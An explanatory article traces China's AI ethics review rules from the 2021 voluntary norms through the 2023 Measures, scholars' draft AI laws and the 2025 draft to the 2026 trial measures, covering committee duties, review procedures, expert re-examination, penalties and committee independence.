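# China's ethics review rules for artificial intelligence, from the 2021 norms to the 2026 trial measures

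## From voluntary norms to a general duty of ethics review, 2021–2023

An ethics review committee examines a research project before it starts and decides whether it may go ahead. Its members are usually specialists in the field, along with ethicists, lawyers and somebody from outside the organisation. The practice comes from medicine, where committees protect patients and volunteers. China has extended it to artificial intelligence, and since spring 2026 has had review rules specifically for AI, the Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial), or "2026 Measures". The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and nine other departments adopted them on 20 March and announced them on 3 April, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026).

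The 2026 Measures build on an older ethics review duty that covers all the sciences. In September 2021 the national ethics text for AI was advisory. By December 2023 some AI organisations had to maintain their own ethics review committee, and others had to submit certain projects to another organisation's committee.

### The 2021 Norms

On 25 September 2021 the National New Generation AI Governance Specialist Committee, a state-backed expert group, issued the Ethical Norms for New Generation AI (the "2021 Norms"). The text of the 2021 Norms describes them as a more detailed version of the principles the committee had published two years earlier, which are translated in DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers ‘Governance Principles’ for ‘Responsible AI’* (2019). The Ministry of Science and Technology (科技部, MOST) published the full text of the 2021 Norms in its announcement *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布*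 (2021).

Six basic requirements apply to everyone who works with AI. They are to advance human welfare, promote fairness and justice, protect privacy and security, keep AI controllable and trustworthy, strengthen accountability, and improve ethical literacy. Most are very general. The requirement on control is more specific in that people should be able to refuse an AI service, and to leave an AI interaction or shut down a system at any time.

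Articles 5 to 22 set out eighteen specific requirements. Five concern management, which the Norms define as planning, regulation, standard-setting and resource allocation. Officials should, for example, monitor risks and respect the limits of their own powers. The four on research and development cover self-discipline, data quality, transparency and bias. Another four apply to suppliers, who should, among other things, tell users when a product contains AI and prepare for emergencies. The last five apply to users, who should avoid misuse, report security flaws and learn to operate the systems properly.

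The 2021 norms mention review twice, both times in the part on research and development. Article 10 calls on developers to conduct "self-review" and avoid AI research that violates ethics. Article 13 calls for stronger ethics review during data collection and algorithm development, to avoid bias. Neither article specifies who should do the review, at what point in a project, or whether the reviewer can stop the project. The only committee mentioned in the text is the expert group that issued it, and none of the 25 articles requires an organisation to have an ethics committee.

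The norms also set no penalties. Article 20 uses the language of prohibition, for instance against using AI for illegal activities or to endanger national security, but attaches no sanction of its own. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in the introduction to its translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), that the document contains no method of enforcement and no punishment for violators.

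The Norms had some effect on later rules. Article 24 invites authorities, companies and universities to write more specific rules based on the Norms, and at least one local government did. *重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引* (重庆市科学技术局, 2024), the Chongqing science bureau's guideline on ethics review, cites the 2021 Norms among its legal and policy bases. It also adds the "management, research and development, supply and use" of AI, which are the Norms' four headings, to the activities that need review.

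### AI as a priority field, 2022

The push for compulsory review came from science policy as a whole, where the notorious case was in biology. Caixin's *How China Is Sharpening Ethics Rules for Scientific Research* (2023) begins with the gene-edited babies of late 2018, which drew almost universal condemnation of the Chinese scientist responsible.

In March 2022 the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and of the State Council, China's cabinet, published the Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics (the "2022 Opinions"). Opinions of this kind are policy instructions to lower authorities. Officials presented the 2022 Opinions as the country's first national guideline on the subject, according to Xinhua's *Sci-tech ethics guideline to effectively prevent risks* (2022). The full text, in 新华社's *中共中央办公厅 国务院办公厅印发《关于加强科技伦理治理的意见》* (2022), names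 AI, the life sciences and medicine as key fields. It requires ethical norms and guidelines for them, and research into legislation during the 2021–2025 five-year plan so that important norms could eventually become law. Its sentence on compulsory committees became binding, word for word, in 2023.

### Shenzhen's city-level committee

Shenzhen legislated before the national ministries did. Its AI industry regulation, 深圳市人大常委会's *深圳经济特区人工智能产业促进条例* (2022), passed the standing committee of the city's people's congress in August 2022 and took effect on 1 November. Most of its 73 articles promote the industry, with provisions on funding, data, computing power and talent. The chapter on governance provides for an ethics committee, but not the kind that sits inside a hospital or a company.

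Article 65 requires the Shenzhen government to set up a single AI ethics committee for the whole city. The committee must draft ethical safety norms, study how data and algorithms affect information rights, social ethics and employment, and publish guides, white papers and examples of good corporate practice. It must also assess and supervise how the city's AI companies follow the norms. The municipal industry department handles the committee's daily work. The article does not require the committee to approve individual projects before they begin.

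Article 72 makes organisations and individuals in AI research and application responsible for reviewing their own products and services for possible harm to national interests, public safety, commercial order and personal rights. It does not require them to form a committee for this. The penalty clause covers a separate list of forbidden acts, such as discriminating against users by race or sex, infringing privacy, or using algorithms for unfair pricing. That list ends with a catch-all for other breaches of law and ethical safety norms, so an authority could perhaps penalise a company that skipped its self-review, but the regulation sets no specific penalty for this.

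### The 2023 Measures

The Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial), the "2023 Measures", introduced a general national duty of ethics review. MOST and nine other bodies, including MIIT and the science and technology committee of the Central Military Commission, published them on 8 October 2023, and they took effect on 1 December. Their stated purpose, according to Xinhua's *China unveils trial guideline on review of sci-tech ethics* (2023), was to deal with unclear responsibilities and irregular procedures in ethics review.

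Under the Measures, whether an AI project needs a review and whether the organisation needs its own committee are separate questions, and the answers can differ.

Article 2 of the official text, 科技部's *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), settles which projects need review. It covers four kinds of activity:

- research with human participants, including work that uses human biological samples or personal data;
- research with laboratory animals;
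- research that involves neither directly but may create ethical risks for life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development;
- anything else for which laws, administrative regulations or other national provisions require an ethics review.

AI work can fall under the first, third or fourth of these. A hospital that trains a diagnostic model on patient records would come under the first. A system for steering what millions of people read could come under the third, because it might affect public order. For the fourth, *Redefining Ethical Boundaries for AI-powered Research*, by the law firm Zhong Lun, cites the internet regulator's rules on recommendation algorithms and on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated text, images, sound and video). It notes that Article 7 of each requires providers to have a management system for ethics review. Plenty of AI work would fall outside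 all four, such as a classifier for plant diseases trained only on photographs of leaves.

Under Article 4, organisations that work in "life sciences, medicine, artificial intelligence" and similar fields must set up an ethics committee if their research involves an ethically "sensitive" field. Working on AI is therefore not enough on its own to create the duty. Other organisations that need ethics review may set up a committee according to their circumstances.

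CSET's English translations differ on who has this duty. *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025), its translation of the 2022 Opinions, applies the duty to organisations that work in AI "or" whose research involves sensitive areas, which would cover every AI developer in the country. *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), its translation of the 2023 rules, uses "and". The Chinese wording of the two conditions is the same in both documents, and "and" is the correct translation, so the duty did not narrow between 2022 and 2023.

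The Measures do not define "sensitive", the term that determines who needs a committee, although Article 52 explains "ethical risk" and "minimal risk" (the ordinary risks of daily life, or those of a health check-up). Lawyers at the firm Han Kun noticed the gap the day after publication. 顾, 尤 and colleagues (2023), in *企业或需自设伦理委员会* ("Companies may need to set up their own ethics committees"), regretted that regulators had not drawn a clearer line and thought MOST might issue further guidance. Zhong Lun's summary omits the sensitivity condition and presents the committee as a legal obligation for companies in fields like AI. That is cautious advice for a client, but it goes further than Article 4. More than a year later, the legal scholar 赵 (2025), in *人工智能科技伦理审查制度的体系化建构*, still counted vagueness about the scope of AI ethics review among the system's main faults.

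An organisation without an ethics committee, such as a small company that is not required to run one, must still obtain review if its project falls under Article 2. Article 13 requires it to commission a qualified committee elsewhere, in writing. The same applies to organisations whose committee lacks the necessary competence and to individuals with no employer.

A committee must have at least seven members, with expertise in the relevant science, in ethics and in law. It must include both men and women and people from outside the organisation. Under Article 15, when it reviews work with data and algorithms, it must check that models and systems follow principles of fairness, transparency, reliability and controllability. The 2021 Norms use much the same terms, but a committee can now refuse approval on these grounds.

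Few AI developers seem to have been ready. In *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考*, an article in a Chinese medical ethics journal, 周, 孙 and 周 (2024) reported that most research institutes and companies in AI and other emerging technologies had not yet set up a committee, and that some that knew of the requirement deliberately avoided it. They give no count, so this is an informed impression. Providers of certain algorithms must also register them with the internet regulator, a process known as filing, and according to Zhong Lun a working ethics committee had become an important criterion in that process. A company might therefore want a committee however "sensitive" was defined.

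### The original re-examination list

For some projects the approval of one committee is not enough. The 2023 Measures have an annex of seven activities that need "expert re-examination", a second review by a panel that a provincial authority or a national ministry organises. Four of the seven are biomedical, among them research that alters the genes of human embryos and clinical studies of invasive brain–computer interfaces. The other three concern AI:

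- human–machine integration systems with a strong influence on people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithm models, applications and systems with the capacity to mobilise public opinion and guide social consciousness;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or personal health.

The list sets no thresholds, such as a number of users or a degree of autonomy. Its second item closely resembles a phrase in the internet regulator's rules, under which recommendation services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" must file their algorithms and undergo a security assessment (解, 任 and 周, 2026, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*). The list adds the capacity to guide social consciousness, so it may not cover exactly the same services, but a large news or video feed could plausibly fall under both.

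The Measures do not define "sensitive" or connect the term to the list. A project on the list would be hard to describe as anything but sensitive, but the list is for emerging activities with *major* ethical risks, which suggests that the sensitive field is wider.

The organisation's own committee decides whether a project is on the list. 周 and colleagues thought this was a weak point because researchers often avoid review, knowingly or not, and institutions may report late or not at all. They considered it unrealistic to rely on self-reporting alone.

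### Ranks of rules and the available penalties

The rank of a Chinese rule limits the penalties it can create. Laws come from the National People's Congress or its standing committee. The State Council's administrative regulations rank below laws, and the departmental rules of individual ministries rank below those. Local people's congresses pass regulations for their own areas. Official notices and guidelines, known as "normative documents", carry authority but have the least legal weight. Under the Administrative Penalty Law, a law can create any type of administrative penalty. Where no higher rule covers the matter, a departmental rule can create only a warning, a public reprimand or a limited fine. A normative document cannot create any penalty.

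The 2021 Norms are voluntary guidance and contain no penalties. Shenzhen's regulation had enough legal rank to create its own fines, but it refers to existing national laws instead. The 2023 Measures, though issued by ten bodies, are a normative document and are listed as one on MOST's website.

This is why their Article 47 lists violations, including obtaining approval by fraud, starting a project without the required approval, and skipping expert re-examination for a listed activity, but leaves punishment to the competent authorities under other laws and regulations. 顾 and colleagues identify Article 112 of the Science and Technology Progress Law as one such provision. When research violates scientific ethics, the employer or the authorities can order corrections, and the authorities can stop the work, recover public money and confiscate illegal gains. In serious cases, violators can face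 public exposure, administrative penalties and a temporary ban from publicly funded research.

Article 112, however, sets penalties for unethical research, and failing to set up a committee does not clearly count as unethical research. Article 47 does not name this failure as a violation either, so it could count only under the article's final clause on "other" breaches. To penalise an AI company for this alone, an authority would first have to show that the company's work was in a sensitive field, and then find a higher-ranking rule that the omission had broken.

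## Ethics committees in scholars' draft AI laws, 2023–2025

A national AI law could supply that higher-ranking rule. The State Council's 2023 legislative plan listed an AI law among the drafts it was preparing for the standing committee of the National People's Congress, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* ("An AI law: necessity and feasibility"), a symposium of legal scholars. Academics soon wrote two full proposals. The Model Law, from a project at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institute, went through three main versions between August 2023 and March 2025. A group from seven universities released the other proposal, the AI Law (Scholars' Draft), in March 2024. Neither is an official bill or has legal force.

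Drafts like these sometimes contribute directly to legislation, but others have no effect. In *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, a forum of outside experts on the first Model Law, Webster and Zhou give the example of China's privacy law. A CASS team wrote a draft in 2005 at a government office's request, but the work stalled for years, and little of that draft is visible in the law that took effect in 2021.

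### The Model Law, version 1.0

Zhou Hui, a specialist in internet law at CASS, led the team behind the Model Law. Its research project was specifically about China's system of AI ethics review and regulation, so the brevity of the main provision is surprising. Article 40 of the text, in DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), is a single sentence. AI researchers, developers and providers must carry out science and technology ethics reviews "in accordance with relevant national regulations". (The translation has "should" where this means a legal duty.)

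Article 40 sets no threshold of size or risk and does not specify when a review must happen. It also does not mention a committee or its members, independence or registration. All of this would depend on the national regulations. Version 1.0 came out about two months before the 2023 Measures were published. If the draft had later become law, those Measures would presumably have supplied the details, including who needs a committee.

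Ethics review would matter more for AI on the "negative list", a government list of products and services that need a permit. Under Article 24, a company would need the permit before starting research and development, not just before release. Article 25(4) makes a sound ethics review system a condition for the permit, and Article 26(5) requires the applicant to submit that system and evidence of how it works in practice. The authority would normally have 45 days to decide. A company without a review system could therefore not lawfully start work on a listed product. However, the required system is not necessarily a committee, and the draft does not specify what would go on the list.

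Article 43(6) comes closest to requiring a committee. It requires developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on, to set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise research and development. This is stricter than the 2023 Measures, which require a committee to include some outsiders but not a majority. The article applies to foundation models of any size. However, it does not call the body an ethics committee or give it power to approve or stop a project.

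Article 61 sets the penalties for breaching Articles 40 and 43. The authority could order corrections, issue a warning, confiscate illegal gains and suspend the service. A company that refused to make corrections would face a fine of up to 1 million yuan, and in serious cases up to 50 million yuan or 4% of the previous year's revenue. The people directly responsible could also be fined. A foundation model developer without its independent body would clearly be in breach, but any other company without an ethics committee would be in breach only if the national regulations required it to have one.

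### Versions 2.0 and 3.0

CASS issued a minor update, version 1.1, on 7 September 2023, according to Akin Gump's *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023). Version 2.0 followed in April 2024. MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reports that the group had by then grown to include experts from 20 academies and universities and one company, some of them government advisers on AI legislation.

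According to the drafters' summary in *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024), this version kept the negative list and the duties of developers and providers. In Yang and colleagues' symposium, Zhou Hui lists ethics review among the general duties of both groups. The main addition for ethics review was a national committee of AI ethics experts, which the government's AI authority would set up to study ethical questions and guide reviews. Like Shenzhen's city-level committee, it would operate above the company level and would not replace the committee inside each company.

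Version 2.0 also relaxed the filing rules. Under Article 44 of version 1.0, every provider outside the negative list had to register its product or service within ten working days of launch. According to Zhou, version 2.0 requires only providers with a certain number of users to file, and it exempts organisations that only do research and development. Zhou does not mention a user threshold for ethics review.

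Version 3.0 appeared on 29 March 2025 at a forum on AI and the rule of law. Legal Daily's *智能向善的新解法* (2025) lists embedding ethics governance in the whole life cycle of a technology among the draft's new ideas. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, a summary of the text by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, also describes ethics review mechanisms that operate throughout the life cycle. This suggests a move from one review before a project begins to repeated reviews as a system is trained, released and changed. Neither account mentions requiring each company to have a committee.

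The whistleblower provision in version 3.0 could be important for ethics review, though that is not its stated purpose. The Shenzhen health commission's *《医学人工智能治理综合评价指标体系》解读*, a note on standards for medical AI, describes it as an internal whistleblower system to strengthen safety supervision of AI research and use. The 2023 Measures rely heavily on self-reporting, and employees would often know when a project had skipped its review. They could safely report it only if the protection covers breaches of ethics rules as well as safety problems.

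### The Scholars' Draft of 2024

Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law and Yang Jianjun of the Northwest University of Political Science and Law helped draft the second proposal (Zhang and Yang, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*). Zhang writes in the symposium that the group deliberately put ethics ahead of all other basic principles. Article 3 accordingly requires AI developers, providers and users to prevent and control ethical risks "in accordance with law".

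The operative provisions are weaker than this placement suggests. The full text, in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), has no equivalent of Article 40 of the Model Law. Article 42 instead requires developers and providers to carry out a safety risk assessment before they offer a product or service, and to repeat it after significant changes. One of the four things they must check is whether an ethics review has taken place "in accordance with law". They can do the assessment themselves or hire a third party, and must keep the report for at least three years.

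So the assessment would check whether somebody had carried out a review that other rules already required. Article 58(iii) leaves the detailed rules on ethics review to a national coordination body and the ministries. Article 68 provides for an expert committee with members from technology, law, ethics, social science and medicine, but the government would set it up, and it would advise on AI safety and security.

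No article requires or encourages a company to have its own ethics committee. Article 52 does require developers and providers of "critical AI" to set up a specialised security management body and report the name of the person in charge to the authorities. Critical AI includes AI used in essential infrastructure, AI with a major effect on people's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain level of computing power, parameters or use. The drafters could have made ethics committees compulsory for the same category, but they used it only for security.

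A company would therefore face no penalty for lacking a committee. It could, however, be fined for skipping the risk assessment, under Article 82's general fines for breaches of the law. These are close to the fines in the Model Law, but with a higher ceiling of 5% of turnover in serious cases. Article 93 would allow reduced penalties, or none, for a company that had an effective compliance system and cooperated with investigators.

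Article 95 excludes AI scientific research and free and open-source AI from the law. The research exclusion is odd given that ethics review began as a check on research. A university laboratory would still be subject to the 2023 Measures but would not face the new law's fines. The open-source exclusion, taken literally, would cover even a powerful model that a company released for free public use. The Model Law is stricter. Version 1.0 exempts neither area, and version 2.0 offers providers of free, open-source AI only reduced liability, under certain conditions.

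### Arguments over a statutory duty

In the symposium, Zhou Hui begins the case for a law by arguing that the existing rules, including the 2023 Measures and Shenzhen's regulation, rank too low and are too limited in scope and regulatory tools. This is a good argument for putting the duty of review into a law, but it supports Article 40 less clearly, because that article would refer companies to the same low-ranking rules for the content of the duty.

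Other scholars stress prevention. Han Xuzhi of the East China University of Political Science and Law, also writing in the symposium, contrasts China's approach with that of the EU, whose AI Act applies when a system is placed on the market or put into service. Han argues that Chinese law should cover the whole chain, including development. Zhao Jingwu and Zhou Ruijue of Beihang University want ethics review at every stage, from design to commercial use. Early review helps because a company can change its training data or drop a feature more cheaply before launch than afterwards.

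Han would nevertheless exempt pure research, arguing that many university laboratories would otherwise have to carry out risk assessments and meet data quality requirements, which would slow innovation. The exemption would depend on whether the work results in a product or service for others, but a laboratory may not know this when the project starts, which is when an ethics committee would normally review it.

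The most concrete objection is that ethics review overlaps with the evaluation of large models. According to Cheng Ying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under MIIT, companies commonly report that they cannot tell how the two relate and that the two partly duplicate each other. Cheng proposes a law that sets up a single system of assessment and review and makes clear which regulator is in charge.

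Version 1.0 of the Model Law might have made the problem worse. In Webster and Zhou's forum, Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety consultancy, pointed out that the draft did not explain how the negative list related to MOST's ethics reviews. A developer of a highly autonomous system could have needed a permit, an ethics review and an expert re-examination, each with separate paperwork. Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, raised a similar concern about overlapping filings and security assessments, but thought companies could handle some of the new duties through existing compliance programmes.

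The drafters hoped to reduce duplication with a single National AI Office. Another contributor to the forum, Mingli Shi, doubted that a new office would be enough. China's privacy law gave the internet regulator a coordinating role, but several ministries still share privacy supervision. Shi thought the AI office would need explicit powers and that the existing agencies' powers would need limits.

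Cost is a particular worry for small firms. Cheng writes that they generally know little about the current rules, and that a law that treats all firms alike could give large companies a competitive advantage. Cheng proposes simpler filing and cheaper testing for small firms but does not discuss ethics committees directly. The same concern applies to committees, since a company with ten employees would struggle to find seven qualified members. A law could avoid this problem by continuing to let firms commission an outside committee. According to Zhou and colleagues, version 3.0 of the Model Law offers small and medium-sized firms tax incentives and third-party evaluation.

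Qiheng Chen made a related point in the forum, that open-source models may come from researchers who lack the resources for continuous compliance. The later drafts addressed this concern. Version 2.0 reduced liability, and the Scholars' Draft included the full exemption.

Compulsory committees might also produce little more than paperwork. Zhao Jingwu's (赵精武) 2025 article on the AI ethics review system finds that review in China is often a formality. Zhao regards an ethics review as a judgement, based on non-compulsory social norms, about whether a project is reasonable. Zhao would require committees only in sensitive research fields, and authorities would then consider their findings alongside a safety risk assessment. This proposal is compatible with Zhao's earlier call for review at every stage, provided that companies outside those fields can get reviews elsewhere. It is also close to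 what Article 4 of the 2023 Measures already requires, so it would still need a definition of "sensitive".

### The status of a national AI law

As of December 2026, China has no comprehensive AI law. The National People's Congress included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft has been published, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. The new Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law commits the state to support AI innovation and to strengthen ethical governance, risk prevention and security supervision, but it creates no detailed duties for companies.

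Scholars still disagree about how quickly and how strictly to legislate. Wang Yi (2026), in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*, argues for a dedicated law because rules scattered across fields leave gaps in some places and duplicate supervision in others. *中國人工智能立法：從防風險到求適配* (2026), an essay in a Hong Kong journal, reports that China has stepped up research on an AI law and will move forward with drafting. It warns against early, strict and comprehensive regulation that treats all AI alike.

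A law could add powers to ethics review that ministries cannot create on their own. The 2026 Measures cite the Science and Technology Progress Law as one of their legal bases, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, but ministerial measures cannot set fines as large as those in the scholars' drafts. Ministries also cannot create a new permit through their own rules, so making ethics review a condition for one, as Article 25 of the Model Law does, would need higher-ranking legislation.

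Under Article 66 of version 1.0, a developer would also have to pay compensation if it failed in its duties under the law and its AI infringed somebody's personal rights, unless it could prove it was not at fault. A skipped ethics review could then count against the developer in a civil suit, even if no regulator had noticed it.

Neither Version 1.0 of the Model Law nor the Scholars' Draft would by itself make ethics committees compulsory. Both leave that question to other rules, so under a law based on either draft, ministries would still have to decide which companies need a committee.

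## The August 2025 draft and the steps of a review

In August 2025, without waiting for a law, MIIT and ten other bodies published draft measures on AI ethics management and services (the "2025 draft"). They accepted public comments until 22 September. The final version, the 2026 Measures, kept the main steps of the draft's review procedure, all its time limits and its article numbers.

Sources give two dates for the draft's release. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), a translation of the whole draft, and Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2025) give 7 August. China Law & Practice's *Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025), the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) and *人工智能月刊* (2025), a newsletter from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree, give 22 August. The newsletter and CSET link to the same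 page on MIIT's website, so there was only one release. The notice itself may be dated 7 August, but comments probably opened on 22 August, which would make the comment period a full month. MLex's *China moves to sharpen ethical rules for AI research, development* (2025) reported the draft as news on 26 August.

CSET and Merits & Tree name the same eleven issuing bodies: MIIT, the internet regulator, the state planning commission, MOST, the agriculture and culture ministries, the health commission, the central bank, the financial regulator, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the China Association for Science and Technology. Mayer Brown's description adds up to twelve, apparently because of a miscount.

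### Activities covered and the duty to have a committee

Article 2 of the draft covers AI research and development in mainland China that may create ethical risks in the areas the 2023 Measures name, such as health and public order. It adds risks to human dignity, so a hiring system that ranks applicants by their facial expressions could need a review even if it harmed nobody's health. The article also covers anything else for which national rules require an AI ethics review.

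Mayer Brown summarises the scope as research, development and application. The article gives only research and development as examples, so it is unclear whether a hospital that buys and uses a finished system needs its own review.

Article 9 of the draft used a different test from the 2023 Measures for which organisations need a committee. It would have required one in every organisation "with the necessary prerequisites", in CSET's translation. The Chinese phrase (有条件的单位) roughly means organisations that have the means to set one up. Under this test, a large company could have needed a committee even if none of its research was ethically sensitive, and a small laboratory in a sensitive field could have argued that it lacked the means. The draft did not define the prerequisites, and the final text restored the 2023 test.

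### The application

The organisation has to work out first whether a project falls under the rules. Under Article 9 of the 2023 Measures, it assesses the project's ethical risks with a method that its committee has drawn up. If the project is covered, the project leader applies to the committee. The application has three main parts:

- a project plan, with the aims, staff, funding, workings of the algorithms, sources of data, testing methods, planned products and expected users;
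- an assessment of the ethical risks, with a plan to prevent and control them;
- a signed commitment to follow AI ethics and research integrity rules.

The draft also required applicants to assess the risks of misuse and abuse, wording that the final text omits.

The committee decides whether to accept the application. If documents are missing, it must list all of them at once, which stops it from sending the applicant away repeatedly. It then chooses a general, simplified or emergency procedure according to how likely and severe the risks are and how urgent the case is. Neither version sets a deadline for accepting an application, and the 30-day limit for a decision starts only on acceptance, so a committee could take much longer than 30 days without breaking the rule.

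### The general procedure

Under the general procedure, the committee reviews a project at a meeting led by its chair or a deputy. At least five members must attend, and between them they must cover AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. The committee can invite outside advisers who have no direct interest in the project, but they cannot vote.

Article 15 of the draft lists what reviewers should focus on. For fairness, they look at the diversity of the data and measures against bias and "algorithmic exploitation". For control, they check that the system can handle extreme conditions and that users can intervene in its basic operation. Developers should also disclose the system's purpose, logic and risks, and keep logs detailed enough to trace a fault to a particular stage and a responsible person. The staff must be qualified, and the project's benefits must justify its risks. The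 final text adds a separate heading for privacy.

None of these criteria has a numerical threshold. For example, the rules do not specify how much worse a diagnostic model may perform for women than for men before it counts as unfair. Two competent committees could therefore reach opposite decisions on the same project.

The committee must decide within 30 calendar days of accepting the application. It can extend this deadline if the case is complex or material is missing, but it must state the new deadline. It can approve the project, refuse it, or require changes and a second review. The 2023 Measures also allow approval subject to changes, without a second review. The AI rules do not list this option, so an AI project that needs only a small correction might have to go through a second review.

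An applicant who disagrees with a decision has three working days to appeal to the committee that made it. If the grounds are good, the committee must make a new decision within seven working days. The rules provide no appeal to a higher body. People whom an approved project might affect cannot appeal, but they can complain to the organisation or the authorities.

After approval, the project leader must report any change in the ethical risks. The committee carries out follow-up reviews, generally at least every 12 months, and can suspend or end the project. Organisations in a joint project can recognise each other's reviews.

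### Simplified reviews and service centres

The simplified procedure requires only two members, chosen by the chair. It is available in three situations: when the risks are no greater than those of daily life, when the team makes a small change to an approved plan without worsening the balance of risk and benefit, and when a follow-up review concerns a project that has not changed much. The two members can approve a project, but if they reach a negative opinion, have doubts or disagree with each other, the case moves to the general procedure.

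This procedure matters for AI because developers update their models so often that a full meeting for every new version would be impractical. However, a series of small updates could add up to a very different system, and the rules do not define a "minor" change.

A service centre reviews a project when the organisation has no committee, or has one that cannot meet the requirements for AI review. The organisation commissions the centre and the project leader applies to it. People who work independently must commission a centre themselves. Under the 2023 Measures, such cases go to another organisation's committee, which may have little reason to take on the extra work. Service centres, by contrast, must have full-time specialist staff. They can also offer training and advice, and the local or national authority that set them up supervises them.

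Merits & Tree thought the centres would solve a practical problem for organisations with no means of review. This depends on authorities creating the centres, which Article 11 allows but does not require. MLex reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, MIIT's research institute, was preparing a centre and planned to speed up the work in the second half of 2026.

### Expert re-examination

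Once the committee or service centre has approved a project on the re-examination list, the project goes to expert re-examination. The 2025 draft's list repeats the three AI entries from 2023: human–machine systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; systems that can mobilise public opinion; and highly autonomous decision systems in settings with safety or health risks. A wearable device that alters its user's mood might fall under the first entry. MIIT and MOST can change the list as needed. An April 2026 China Electronics News explainer on the final measures lists the same three activities.

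State-owned enterprises under the central government, and universities, research institutes and hospitals directly under central bodies, apply to the relevant national ministry for the re-examination. All other organisations, including private companies, apply to the responsible provincial department. Article 26 exempts some projects that already face ethical checks under other rules, such as those on generative AI.

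The ministry or province then forms a panel under the 2023 Measures. The panel has at least five experts, including leading specialists in the field and specialists in ethics and law. Members of the committee that approved the project cannot take part, and panel members must declare any direct interest. The panel checks whether the first review was lawful and whether it assessed the risks and safeguards fully and reasonably. In doing so, it takes account of the needs of technological development and the state of Chinese science.

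The panel must either agree or disagree with the first review, by a two-thirds majority of all its members. The authority has 30 days from receiving the application to return the result. The original committee then makes the final decision "based on" the panel's opinion. The rules do not explicitly make a negative opinion binding, but a committee that approved a project despite one would have difficulty showing that it had complied with them.

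### A hospital triage system

Suppose a private company is developing software that decides, without a nurse's approval, which emergency patients a doctor sees first. A mistake could delay treatment for a heart attack, so the project falls under Article 2. It probably also falls under the re-examination list, which includes highly autonomous systems in settings with health risks. If a nurse had to confirm every decision, the company could argue that the system was not highly autonomous, and the list does not specify how much human involvement would be enough.

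The company's ethics committee accepts the application on 1 March. Its members might ask whether the training data include enough children and patients from rural hospitals, how staff can override a ranking, and what happens if the software fails during a busy night. They have until 31 March to complete the first review, unless they extend the deadline.

If the committee passes the project, the company applies to the provincial department. The department receives the application on 5 April and has until 5 May to reply. The two reviews can therefore take up to 60 days, plus the time the company needs to prepare its second application. If the panel agrees and the committee gives final approval on 10 May, the first follow-up review is generally due by 10 November, because projects on the list need one at least every six months, twice as often as other projects.

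The company must also register the project on a national platform within 30 days of approval. If it later adapted the software to decide which patients can go home without seeing a doctor, the risks would change considerably, and it would probably need a new review and a new re-examination.

In a public emergency such as an epidemic, a review should generally take no more than 72 hours. For a project on the list, the committee's work before re-examination should generally take no more than 36 hours. The AI rules set no emergency limit for the panel, but the 2023 Measures count its work as part of the 72 hours. If that rule still applies and the committee uses its full 36 hours, the panel would have 36 hours left.

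The review would thus shrink from sixty days to three. The 2023 Measures forbid using an emergency to justify avoiding review or lowering its standards, but a committee can hardly examine training data as thoroughly in a day and a half as in a month. For the triage company, a good risk assessment prepared in advance would probably matter more than anything the committee could do in that time.

### The independence of in-house committees

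Under Article 16, a committee that the developer appoints can refuse to approve the developer's projects, and under Article 17 it can stop a project it approved earlier. It is less certain whether the committee would use these powers against an important product. Geopolitechs describes the core of the Chinese system as self-review by institutions, and the committee depends on the developer for staff, offices and money.

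The rules contain several safeguards, most from the 2023 Measures. The organisation must take effective steps to let the committee work independently. The committee must have rules on conflicts of interest, and members must give impartial opinions and withdraw from cases when those rules require it. Some members must come from outside the organisation. The organisation must register the committee's membership, charter and working rules with the national platform and submit an annual report on its work.

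A decision needs the support of at least two-thirds of the members present. At a meeting of five, the committee therefore needs four votes to either approve or refuse a project. If it splits three to two, it can do neither, and the project leader cannot lawfully start work.

Interfering with a review is a violation. Committee members also commit a violation if they abuse their power or help someone get a fraudulent approval. If the organisation or its head is suspected of a violation, a higher authority investigates. For a private company with no body above it, this would be the provincial science department. A chief executive who ordered the committee to approve a product would risk an outside investigation if someone reported the order.

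The safeguards have gaps. Neither set of rules specifies who appoints or removes members, and neither protects an employee on the committee from being dismissed or passed over for promotion after an unpopular vote. One or two outsiders on a committee of seven would seem to meet the requirement, and the company can presumably choose and pay them. The AI rules also do not clearly require an outsider to attend the meeting, because the attendance provision refers to a list of professional backgrounds. Organisations should make their review procedures public but do not have to publish their decisions, so the public cannot see how often a committee refuses approval.

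A company that dislikes its committee's decision cannot simply take the project to a service centre, since the centres are for organisations with no committee or an inadequate one. The rules do not address the possibility that a company might declare its own committee inadequate after a refusal.

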